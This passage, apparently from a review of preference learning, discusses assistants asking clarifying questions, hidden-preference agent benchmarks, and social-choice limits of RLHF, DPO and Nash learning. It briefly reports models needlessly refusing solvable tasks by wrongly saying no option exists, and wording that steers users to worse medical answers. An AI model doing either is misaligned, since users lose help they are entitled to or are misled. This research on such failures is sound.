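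Role-playing simulators can still help. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, an assistant trained by role-play with varied personalities beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, while one trained on realistic users beat it 68.4% of the time. Suh and colleagues didn't include the varied-personality version in their human study.

### Asking well and using the reply

The value of asking also depends on *q*, the chance that the assistant gets the task right once the user has replied. Current methods may be worse at this than at deciding when to ask. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about company finances. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked about ambiguous questions. Afterwards, they correctly chose to ask 71% and 68% of the time, but when they asked, they reached the right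 final answer only 18% and 28% of the time.

Some of these failures began with a bad question. The scoring counted any clarifying question as the correct action, but the simulated user gave no useful reply if the question missed the point. Whatever the cause of the failure, if *q* were 0.28 in the flight example, asking would be worth 0.18, and the assistant would do better to book the cheapest flight at once. Training a model to ask more can therefore make it less useful unless it also learns to ask the right question and use the reply.

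Asking more questions doesn't solve this. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of questions that users could answer fell. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points from a model's score for the questions it asks, which changes how models compare. Llama 4 Scout often identified what the user wanted in the end, but scored poorly because of the deductions and penalties it had accumulated by then.

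### Hidden preferences in travel and shopping

Three benchmarks test whether agents (models that act through tools such as a flight search) find out what a user wants and act on it. All three use simulated users, so they share some of the problems described above.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with a simulated traveller who gives the basic details of a trip and reveals preferences only when the agent asks about them or has made no progress for several turns. Even then, the traveller only hints, for example by mentioning a packed schedule when they want a direct flight. The agent searches a database that contains a few suitable options among many unsuitable ones, and gets 1 point for the best option, 0.8 for another suitable one and 0 for the rest. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33, across more than 400 test scenarios. No model uncovered more than 27%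 of the preferences by asking.

*ACCORD* (2026) covers more of what happens to preferences during a task. Its simulated users have four kinds of preference, each with its own rule for when the user reveals it. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five models, satisfied each kind in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Kind of preference | Example | What the agent must do | Shopping | Travel |
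|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | A buyer of running shoes hasn't given a size | Ask about it | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | A traveller would like a king-size bed but can do without | Find out what can give way | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | The colour the buyer wants is out of stock | Explain this and agree on an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by information | The buyer learns that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates and then wants them | Mention the feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

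The scores for flexible preferences partly reflect generous marking, because an agent gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. The shopping figure for triggered preferences is based on only about 35 preferences. Satisfying every preference at once was much harder. Claude completed at least 93% of the tasks in both settings but met every preference in only 26% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones.

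Triggered preferences are especially hard to reconcile with premise 3. When asked what they want, people can't mention a feature they don't know exists, and a rater comparing two early messages can't choose the one that would have revealed it. These preferences form within a single conversation, much as Slovic described, unlike tastes that change over months.

Telling the agents to consider, before each step, what they didn't know made little difference to Claude's rate of perfect results, which went from 26% to 29% in shopping and from 21% to 19% in travel. With the same instruction, a weaker Llama model asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 96% to 23%.

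*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides much less about the user. Its agents can read a profile of the traveller, including preferred pace and tolerance for walking, before writing a minute-by-minute plan for a trip in China. In the benchmark's 153 conversations, which contain 570 user messages, users add requirements, ask for impossible things or run into bad weather. Each time, the agent must decide whether to plan, ask a question or say that no plan will work.

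Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best travel plans overall. It scored 0.88 for feasibility and 0.90 for explicit requirements, but 0.64 for preferences implied by the traveller's profile. Four language models also played the traveller and rated each activity on factors such as fatigue and time pressure. Gemini scored 0.51 on these ratings, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.52. Nearly all of Gemini's valid plans (99%) had a problem with pace, such as too little rest.

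That last figure may reflect a strict standard as much as bad plans. All 18 models, including small ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.52 with the simulated travellers, although their scores for workable plans ranged from 0.43 to 0.88. Either every model's plans are about equally tiring, or the simulated travellers give good and bad plans nearly the same score. Ratings of the same plans by people who had taken similar trips would help show which is true.

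### Missed intent or missing ability

An agent may plan a bad trip because it misunderstood the traveller, or because it knew what the traveller wanted but couldn't find it or fit it into a schedule. Developers need to tell these failures apart, because a better search tool won't help an agent that never asks about luggage.

A simple way to separate these two causes of failure is to run each task twice, once with the preferences hidden and once with all of them stated at the start. An agent that succeeds only when the preferences are stated has failed to discover the user's intent, while one that fails both times lacks some other ability. The benchmarks' main results don't include this comparison, but some of their figures suggest one cause or the other.

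In UserBench, agents fail mostly because they don't discover what the user wants. The three best models formed valid searches 74 to 82% of the time, but only 24 to 29% of their messages to the user drew out a real preference. When Qian and colleagues let the agents suggest several options and counted the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. It could find suitable options but couldn't identify which one the user wanted, so suggesting more of them raised its score.

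Other results suggest that agents have trouble using information they already have. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered more preferences than any other model in UserBench but didn't get the highest score. In Trip+, Gemini was given the traveller's profile and handled dates, hotels and budgets almost perfectly, but scored 0.39 on comfort and pace. This may partly reflect a limit on planning, since a traveller's preferred pace affects every activity in the plan, while a date can be checked once. In one set of conversations, where requirements accumulated and a later message was ambiguous, Gemini carried out only 41% of what the user had just asked for.

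The benchmarks also can't show that preference training caused these failures. They test finished models with different training histories, and all of those models now have successors. The experiments that changed the reward and kept the model fixed are better evidence of the cause.

### When stated preferences leave the choice open

An agent can also fail by assuming that a user's stated preferences settle a choice when they don't. Suppose a traveller ranks a direct flight first, an aisle seat second, a free bag third and a meal fourth. One ticket offers the direct flight and the meal, and another offers the aisle seat and the bag. The ranking doesn't determine which ticket the traveller would prefer, because it doesn't show how much more the direct flight matters than the rest. The agent should ask, or at least state its assumption.

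Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI. Almost every time, all four picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, which here would be the direct flight and the meal, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. The models rarely presented this rule as an assumption, and counting the replies that did so as correct hardly improved the results.

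When the models could write programs, they no longer made the errors that long lists had caused on answerable questions. But their answers to open questions, such as the comparison of bundles, were always wrong because the models wrote their assumption into the program. More computation would therefore not fix this failure as it would a slip in reasoning.

Offering "not enough information" as an option helped, but Claude also chose it for some questions that the preferences did settle. Similarly, when the researchers let the models report that no arrangement could satisfy everyone's preferences, the models caught more of the impossible cases but also gave up on many that had a solution. An assistant that made these mistakes would ask needless questions or tell a traveller that no suitable flight exists when one does.

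The problems used ranked lists in a formal layout, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary conversation. But the failure matters for premise 3 because it is hard to spot. The recommended ticket, with the direct flight, matches the traveller's first wish, so a rater has no obvious reason to object.

### When the wording leads to a worse decision

An assistant can understand the user's goal and give accurate information, but present it in a way that leads to a bad decision. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls this rhetorical misalignment. By its definition, this occurs when a person who acts on a message does worse on average than an ideal reasoner would with the same message. The confident answer that the Madrid traveller picked may be an example.

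In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But in 2.8% of cases, on average across the models, a participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one. One question concerned a patient with earwax who could hear well. A participant abandoned the correct answer because the analysis emphasized that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

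The 2.8% includes participants who followed a model that was wrong, so it doesn't measure harm from wording alone. Of those who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so when the model was right. Even the 5.6% may have misread a clear explanation. Participants read the models' own wording, so the study can't show how many would have switched after reading the same facts in neutral language.

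Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording in a simulation. They gave every model the same list of facts to write up, then had one language model read the write-ups in two roles, as a careful reasoner and as a person with common biases. For the five larger models, the careful reader was at most 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the biased one. For the three 8-billion-parameter models, the gap was between 3.0 and 6.4 points.

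The gap for the small models may not be due to rhetoric either. The careful reader's accuracy was 85 to 94% with the larger models' write-ups and 75 to 80% with the small models' write-ups. It should have been about the same for all of them if they contained the same facts, so the small models had probably dropped or garbled some.

There is little sign that preference training makes this problem worse. Among the participants, a small Llama model caused harmful switches in 6.6% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 3.2% after DPO, though each figure reflects only a handful of people. In further simulations where the models chose their own facts, the gap between the careful and the biased reader was smaller after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning for three of the four models and larger for the fourth.

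## What a single reward function learns from people who disagree

In half of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, they picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the whole dataset is given the prompt and the responses but not the instruction the person was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context".

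They trained three reward models on this dataset and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, and the one trained only on harmlessness did so in 4%. The model trained on all the data fell between them at 25%, although the raters had not been asked to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

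In most datasets, the main hidden context is who made each choice. Premise 4 of the standard argument, that one reward function describes everyone, implies that it doesn't matter who chose. If the premise is false, training still produces a reward function, but we then have to ask what it measures.

### Rewards that count wins

Let p(a ≻ c) be the share of people's choices that go to response *a* when they compare it with *c*. If every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the reward model's loss is lowest when, for each response *a*,

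$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a \succ c)$$

The left-hand side adds up how often the reward model predicts that *a* will beat each other response, and the right-hand side adds up how often *a* does beat them. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often overall must get a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is the ranking produced by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

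The proof assumes that pairs are chosen uniformly at random. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend it to data where some responses appear more often than others, so that a win counts in proportion to how common the beaten response is. They also show that DPO follows the same ranking, since the ratio π/π_ref takes the place of the reward. The proof still requires that the two responses in a pair come independently from the same source. If a developer pairs strong responses with other strong responses, the fitted reward might not follow the Borda count.

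When everyone has the same utilities, the response that wins most often is also the best. This also holds when people differ, as long as each person's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. But when one group cares a great deal about a particular response, the response that wins most often may not be the best. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little reading but deprives the others of information they need to afford college.

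A larger reward model can help with some hidden context. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that training reward models on a mixture of preference datasets made the models' predicted probabilities less reliable, but that larger models were affected less. A larger model may be better at inferring from the prompt which kind of judgement applies, but it still can't infer who was judging if the data don't include that.

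### Weak and strong preferences

Suppose an assistant has two possible responses to a prompt, and its users fall into two groups:

| Response | Utility for 60% of users | Utility for 40% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

The larger group slightly prefers A, while the smaller group strongly prefers B, which has nearly twice the average utility. Each user chooses according to the formula given earlier, picking A with probability σ(λ(u_A − u_B)). The result depends on choice sharpness, λ:

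| | λ = 5 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group picks A | 62% | 99% |
| Smaller group picks A | 0.7% | 0% |
| All users pick A | 38% | 60% |
| Fitted reward of A minus that of B | −0.51 | 0.39 |

At λ = 5, the reward model correctly ranks B first. At λ = 50, it ranks A first, and more comparisons would only increase the statistical confidence in that ranking. The ranking changes at about λ = 16.

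At λ = 5, the larger group's choices split 62 to 38 because its members hardly care which response they get, while the smaller group's choices are almost unanimous. A pooled win rate therefore contains some information about how strongly people feel. At λ = 50, a utility gap of 0.1 and a gap of 1 both produce a nearly certain choice, so the data show only which response each person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when choices contain no noise, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

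The inconsistency that makes one person's choice unreliable is therefore useful when developers pool many people's choices, and removing it can do harm. Suppose a developer asks each user about A and B five times and stores only the majority answer. At λ = 5, A's share rises from 38% to 43%, and it would pass 50% if the developer asked about 15 times. Storing every answer avoids this increase.

It is debatable whether a reward should fully reflect strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count tends to give extreme utilities less weight than an average does. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with dangerous and intense wishes. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by rejecting B in every comparison, even against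 responses the rater thinks are worse.

Developers can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible utilities for each response instead of one number, and estimated how much of the variation in utility the responses themselves explained. In one version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range penalises responses that people judge very differently. In another version, this scoring reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32% to 13% without making the model less accurate about helpfulness. The test involved two conflicting written instructions, which are probably easier to detect than a disagreement among people following the same instruction.

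### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The average utility of a response doesn't depend on what people compared it with, but its win rate does. An example from Shirali and colleagues, rescaled here to utilities between 0 and 1 with λ = 10, has two equally large groups and three responses:

| Response | First group | Second group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
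| E | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

D and E are almost tied when people compare them directly, with E winning 50.2% of the time. But D beats F 57% of the time and E beats F only 52% of the time, so D gains on E as F appears more often. E gets the highest reward when F makes up 2% of the responses that developers sample for comparison and D and E make up 49% each, but D overtakes E when F makes up 4%. When all three are equally common, D gets the highest reward at λ = 10 and E does at λ = 5, so noisier choices again lead to the better response.

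The example is close to a tie, and choosing D lowers average utility by only 0.05. But it shows that a developer who adds a few mediocre responses to the data can change which of the good responses the model learns to write, even with unlimited comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues also show that counting wins can favour a compromise. In their example, one third of users want a long summary, one third want a short one, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. The medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, although its average utility is lower (0.25 against 0.33 on the same scale, with λ = 4). They call this promoting mediocrity. But the medium summary gives every user 0.25, while the long one gives two thirds of them nothing, so someone who cares about fairness might prefer the compromise.

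Shirali and colleagues took a real example from a survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, treating the four possible answers as the responses. Borda count ranked the third answer first, though each group ranked it second or third, while average utility was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. They selected this question and report similar discrepancies in other surveys, but they don't show how common such cases are in preference data for language models.

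### A limit for every method

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the loss of average utility can get. They define the distortion of a method as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}$$

In the example with A and B, the ratio at λ = 50 is 0.70/0.36 = 1.94. Distortion is the highest ratio that any population can produce, and a distortion of 1 is perfect. The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that user's own utilities, that λ is the same for everybody, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

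Their first result is that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

The proof constructs a population whose combined choices don't distinguish between any of the responses. Suppose λ = 5 and there are a thousand possible responses, one of them special. For 19.9% of users, the special response has a utility of 1 and every other response has a utility of 0. For the remaining 80.1%, the special response has a utility of 0 and every other response has a utility of 0.1. The minority picks the special response over any other response 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so overall it is chosen in exactly half of its comparisons. Choices between two ordinary responses also split evenly.

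In every comparison in this dataset, the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, so a method can do no better than guess which response is special. It will almost always choose an ordinary response. The average utility of an ordinary response is 0.080, and that of the special one is 0.199, which is 2.5 times as much.

The formula comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steepest at zero. At λ = 5, a very weak preference shifts a person's choice probability by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a full-strength preference shifts it by only 0.49 per unit. The limit of 2.53 is the ratio of these two rates. Many weak preferences can therefore cancel out a few strong ones that add up to more utility. If the logistic function were a straight line, pooled choices would reveal average utility exactly.

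RLHF and DPO do worse than this limit. The table gives bounds for them when the policy is not kept near the reference model and so always writes the response with the highest reward. Most of the figures follow from formulas by Gölz and colleagues. The upper bounds at λ = 5 and λ = 10 use a tighter formula from *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026). That paper shows that the distortion of Borda count is at most twice the limit.

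| λ | Limit for any method | RLHF and DPO, at least | RLHF and DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit exactly.

The limit applies to all methods only if each user makes a single comparison. With two or more comparisons per user, a method could detect that the people who pick the special response over one rival also pick it over the others, which would reveal the minority. RLHF and DPO don't use information about who made each comparison, so the extra comparisons don't help them, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies. Shirali and colleagues found that even a little information about annotators helps. Pairing each comparison with another one by the same person made it possible to partly correct DPO.

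### When the policy must stay near the reference model

Developers normally keep the policy near the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues show that this can make distortion much worse. They replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence and compare a method only with policies that stay within the same limit. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with λ.

Their example has three responses, which might be called excellent, fair and niche. With λ = 10, the numbers are:

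| Response | Utility for nearly everyone | Utility for one user in 2,200 | Average utility | Wins against the excellent response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.9995 | – |
| Fair | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.035% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.050% |

Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve the excellent response. The fair and niche responses almost always lose to it, but the niche one loses slightly less often because a few people strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than the fair one. This matters because the reference model almost never writes the excellent response, and the KL limit prevents the policy from learning to. The policy learns to write the niche response instead of the fair one, and the average utility is about 220 times lower than it could have been.

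At λ = 5, the same construction gives a ratio of only 3, so the exponential growth matters mainly when choices are very sharp. The growth also depends on a mismatch in the construction, where people compared responses that the model would hardly ever write. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the compared responses come from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible, at least for a version that caps the rewards. When they don't, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to λ times the logarithm of the mismatch, so the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. If a response is 100 times more common in the comparisons than in the reference model's output, the logarithm is 4.6.

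This result is another reason to collect comparisons of the model's own responses, as in iterative DPO. The problem is more likely to affect datasets built from other models' responses, such as the one for Olmo 3.

Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large, at any λ, if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. The top-ranked model might therefore be less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

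### From the worst case to ordinary data

These theorems require utilities to be comparable between people, so that a gain of 0.1 for one user is as large as a gain of 0.1 for another. Preference comparisons can't establish this, because they depend only on λ multiplied by the difference in utility. A person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly can therefore produce the same data as one who cares little and chooses carefully.

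Assuming a single λ hides this problem. In the example with A and B, suppose the smaller group still chooses with λ = 5 but the larger group is more careful and has λ = 20. A now wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although nobody's utilities have changed, because a reward model counts careful people as if they had stronger preferences.

A realistic value of λ is also hard to determine. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, λ is about 4.6. The limit is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But they chose the 1% as an illustration rather than measuring it. They also accept that a model with a high average can still serve a diverse population badly, because the average can hide a group that gets very little.

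Above all, distortion describes the worst population that could exist. The population in the proof has a thousand responses and two groups whose sizes balance perfectly, and nothing suggests that ordinary users resemble it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the loss shrinks as people come closer to sharing a favourite. Their result covers any policy that no alternative beats on average when people compare the two. If *G* is the gap between the average utility people would get from their own favourites and the average utility of the best single choice, such a policy loses at most

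$$(\text{limit} - 1) \times G$$

In the example with A and B, users would average 0.76 if each got their own favourite and 0.70 if all got B, so *G* is 0.06. At λ = 5, the loss is at most 1.53 × 0.06 = 0.09, and here it is zero because B wins. For a factual question to which nearly everyone wants the same answer, *G* is close to zero and a single reward function does little harm. *G* is likely to be larger for questions about politics or personal taste.

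Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from these ratings and used held-out ratings to measure utility. With Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture of coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best single choice for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A policy that took group membership into account reduced that group's distortion to 1.08. These losses are modest, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the responses a language model could write.

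Measuring distortion for an actual assistant would require people's utilities as well as their comparisons, and most preference datasets contain only comparisons. The 1-to-100 scores in PRISM are closer to utilities, but one person's 70 may not represent the same utility as another's.

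## Other rules for choosing one policy for many people

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses differently, and each person always chooses according to their ranking:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | A over B over C |
| Second | B over C over A |
| Third | C over A over B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two thirds of people may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No reward function fits these majority preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so it predicts an even split for each pair when the real split is 67 to 33.

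A small change in group sizes breaks that tie. If the first group makes up 34% of people and the others 33% each, A wins slightly more comparisons than B or C and gets the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy then always writes A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If the second group makes up 34% instead, the policy always writes B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue against fitting a reward at all.

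### Nash learning as a game between two policies

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each response a score of its own. One policy is preferred to another if its responses win more than half of their comparisons with the other's. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

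$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's score is their policy's win rate against the other's. When both choose π\*, neither can gain by switching, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. In the cycle, an opponent that always writes the same response has these win rates:

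| Opponent always writes | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 1/2 + (b − c)/6 |
| B | 1/2 + (c − a)/6 |
| C | 1/2 + (a − b)/6 |

These are all at most one half only if *b* ≤ *c*, *c* ≤ *a* and *a* ≤ *b*, so the three probabilities must be equal and the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, the policy writes A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%, so a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained on a cycle among three colours ended up giving each colour about 33% of the time.

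The training algorithm, Nash-MD, has the current policy generate one response and an opponent generate another. It then updates the policy, using the preference model's prediction as the reward. The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. If it were only the latest policy, training could go round the cycle from A to C to B and back to A. The game also applies a KL penalty to each player. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game, but their proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every response, which a neural network does not do. They also note that IPO approximates this equilibrium if it trains on fresh samples from the current policy.

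### What the equilibrium guarantees

Voting theorists already knew this solution as the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how well the maximal lottery and other voting rules satisfy axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have.

One axiom requires choosing the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority, whenever one exists. The maximal lottery always does this, but a fitted reward, which follows the Borda count, may not. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, and someone adds B′, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. If all pairs are equally common, A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B now wins 72.5% because it always beats B′. The reward model therefore now ranks B above A, while Nash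 learning still chooses A.

This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for reward models that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must decide how to measure closeness. Exact copies do not affect maximal lotteries, though near-copies can in some cases.

Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. The Borda count satisfies this, but a reward model that follows the Borda count in theory can violate it in practice. The same parameters have to score every response, so the model may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit many others better. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof of this by Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, for reward models that are linear in fixed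 features. Preference models also have to generalise from limited data, so they may violate unanimity too.

Nash learning also has the best guarantee on average utility that one comparison per user allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the bound given earlier (2.53 at λ = 5), whatever the reference model, the limit on KL divergence or the way developers sample pairs. In the earlier example with an excellent, a fair and a niche response, RLHF chose the niche one. Nash learning avoids this failure because it compares the niche response directly with the fair one, which about 73% of people choose at λ = 10. Oko and colleagues showed that RLHF with capped rewards does nearly as well as Nash learning when the compared responses come from the reference model.

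Nash learning still follows the majority, which is the main objection to it. With only two responses, it always writes the one that more people choose, as a fitted reward would. In the previous section's example, 60% of users slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B. At λ = 50, Nash learning always writes A, which gives an average utility of 0.36 instead of 0.70. It mixes responses when majorities form a cycle, but it doesn't mix them to give a minority its share.

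*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out that the equilibrium guarantees a win rate of only one half against any other policy. Letting users choose from *k* answers can raise the guarantee to k/(k+1), which is two thirds for two answers. Drawing more answers from the Nash policy doesn't achieve this, because if 51% of people prefer A to everything else, all the answers will be A.

### How common cycles are

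Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tested whether representing cycles improves a preference model. Their model predicts the log-odds that people choose one response over another as the sum of two parts:

$$s(y_1, y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + v_1^{\top} W v_2$$

The first part is an ordinary difference in reward. For the second, the model gives each response a unit vector *v*, and the matrix *W* makes the term change sign when the responses swap places. In two dimensions, this term is a constant times the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. If A, B and C have equal rewards and their vectors lie 120 degrees apart, a constant of 0.8 gives log-odds of 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each of these preferences then has a two-thirds chance, so the model fits the cycle exactly. The model runs once per response, whereas a model that reads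 two responses together runs once per pair.

The improvement was small. On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses, the average scores were:

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (Bradley–Terry) | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cyclic part only, better of two versions | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Both parts | 57.6 | 71.0 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the results on questions with several equally good answers, where the combined Llama model scored 74.5% and the reward-only model 73.5%. The percentages imply about 102 such questions, so the two models differ by one question. Removing one component from a larger version of the combined Llama model raised its average score by 0.6 points, even though the component was supposed to help, so some of the gains may be noise.

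Policies trained with the combined model improved more. One won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, while a policy trained with the reward-only Gemma model won 40.9%. But the researchers had also changed the training schedule, relying on the reward at first and phasing in the cyclic part.

None of this shows how often people's preferences form cycles. In their direct test, Huang and colleagues constructed the cycles from ratings on several criteria. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) found cycles in about 6% of randomly generated populations ranking three responses. It also proves that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, if rankings are drawn at random from certain distributions. But real people's rankings are not random, and a cycle among poor responses does no harm if one good response beats them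 all.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of knowledge, but it used measures of language models, such as accuracy and running time, as voters instead of people. It also searched every set of three measures, which gave it many chances to find a cycle. To measure how often people's preferences form cycles, researchers would need many people to compare the same three responses, but most preference datasets contain only one comparison per pair. The case for Nash learning therefore rests more on its guarantees than on evidence of how often cycles occur.

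### Raising the worst-off group

Nash learning can leave a minority with nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward function of group *u*. Developers usually don't know the groups, so the algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to its annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses PPO to raise that group's reward.

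Chakraborty and colleagues motivate this with what they call an impossibility result. They compare the policy RLHF produces with the one that would be best for a particular group, and prove that the group's loss is at least

$$\frac{K\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}{\beta^2}$$

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *K* depends on the models. If a group's share falls from a half to a tenth and nothing else changes, the bound rises by a factor of 1.8. But some of this loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. When groups want different responses, no single policy can be best for all of them, and MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy.

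In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF made GPT-2 write positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF made it write short, positive ones. This was an easy case because a review can be both short and positive.

The second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. As the ratio between the groups grew to ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The algorithm that sorts annotators put all of them in the correct group after four rounds.

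The policies' win rates against the untrained model were less clear-cut. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used equally large groups, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups. The table shows the win rate for the worse-served group in three pairs of groups:

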